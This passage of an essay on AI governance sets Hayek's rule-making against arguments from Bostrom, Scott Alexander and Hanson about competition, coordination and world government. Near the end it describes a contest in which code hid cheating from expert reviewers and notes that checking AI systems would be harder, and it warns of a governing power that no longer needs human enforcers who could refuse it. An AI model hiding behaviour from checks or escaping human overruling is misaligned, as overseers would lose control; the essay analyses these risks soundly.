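The gardener comparison obscures the question of who writes the rules, because a gardener stands outside the garden, while legislators live in the society they regulate. Much of what they know about AI comes from the companies that sell it. Hayek worried about legislators who served interest groups, and in the last volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1979) he proposed a separate assembly to make general rules. People would vote for it once in their lives, in the year they turned 45, and would choose members from their own age group for a single fifteen-year term. These members would have little reason to court donors, but they would still depend on experts, many of whom would work for AI companies.

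Leaving the outcome open also means accepting outcomes in which most people have very little. The landlord who replaced 90 households with machines broke no rule of property or contract. Registering the machines would not have fed anybody, but Hayek's minimum income would have, as long as the government kept paying it.

### Coordinating against competition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks rules that leave the outcome to competition may be dangerous in a different way. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he argued that competition favours whatever spreads fastest, which may not be anything people value. Minds that could copy themselves might find that music, friendship or play wasted resources, and the minds that gave these up would outnumber the rest. Worse, they might stop being conscious, if consciousness didn't help them work.

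Scott Alexander made a similar argument in his 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*. One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each would earn 1,000 dollars a month, but the waste from each farm costs every farm a dollar a month, so they all earn nothing. A filter costs 300 dollars a month. If everyone uses one, everyone earns 700. But a farmer who switches off his filter saves 300 dollars and loses only one to his own waste, so he earns 999 while the others earn 699. If they all copy him, each doing what pays best, they are back to earning nothing.

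Alexander and Hayek both wanted a gardener, but they meant nearly opposite things. Hayek's gardener does not decide how each plant will grow. Alexander's would be a superintelligent AI that watched over the whole universe and stopped competition from destroying what people value.

Assadi calls a future that competition has pushed in a direction almost nobody would have chosen an "evolutionary future". He names three things that could prevent one. A world government could ban practices that are profitable but unwanted. Countries could cooperate closely without one. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a society could ignore its competitors, as hunter-gatherers on remote islands could before farmers had ships to reach them. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that an evolutionary future is certain unless at least one of these exists. Its probability is then at least

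$$P(\text{no government})\times P(\text{no cooperation}\mid\text{no government})\times P(\text{no defence}\mid\text{neither})$$

provided that humanity survives. If each factor is one half, the result is 12.5%. Assadi does not defend any particular number. He wants to show that someone who dismisses the danger must be very confident that at least one of the three will exist. They might also fail to prevent it, since a world government could fall apart.

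The obvious difficulty is who would hold such power. Bostrom called a world with a single highest decision-maker a singleton, and noted that the decision-maker could be a democracy, a dictatorship or a machine. In each case, people who disliked its decisions would have nowhere else to go. Hanson says that central powers that allow only widely approved changes may be worth considering, but he fears the world would vote against one change after another until progress stopped.

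Hanson has since become more willing to steer. In *The End of Culture*, he argues that modern cultures are drifting away from what helps them survive, and proposes replacing accidental selection with "deliberate steering". One of his suggestions is futarchy, his scheme in which citizens vote on goals and betting markets predict which policies will achieve them. Another is to let businesses run much more of society, including its government. He admits that most people hate this idea. His proposals would not satisfy Bostrom either, because Hanson wants governments to aim at what helps a culture survive, and Bostrom worries that people may not value the things that survive best.

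Much coordination doesn't require a world government. The fish farmers only need to agree to use filters and check that everyone does. Assadi describes how fishers at Alanya, in Turkey, solved a similar problem in the 1970s. They divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for them, and moved over by one spot each day, so that everyone had a turn at the best places. The fishers enforced this themselves. Such a rule is compatible with Hayek's gardener because it doesn't fix how much each fisher catches. The ozone treaty is compatible too, since it restricted CFCs without setting the price of refrigerators.

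Checking what AI systems do would be harder than watching a fishing boat. Assadi reports a 2015 contest to write software for verifying that countries were dismantling real nuclear warheads. Contestants had to hide a way to cheat that expert readers of the code would miss. The winning program made an object with very little nuclear material pass as a warhead. An agreement to limit what AI systems may do would face the same problem, with far more code to inspect.

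A body that steers the world would also be more dangerous if it no longer needed people. While it depended on human inspectors, police and soldiers, they could refuse to carry out a bad decision, as German officials refused to carry out Kapp's orders. It would therefore be safer to decide how people could overrule such a body before machines took over those jobs.
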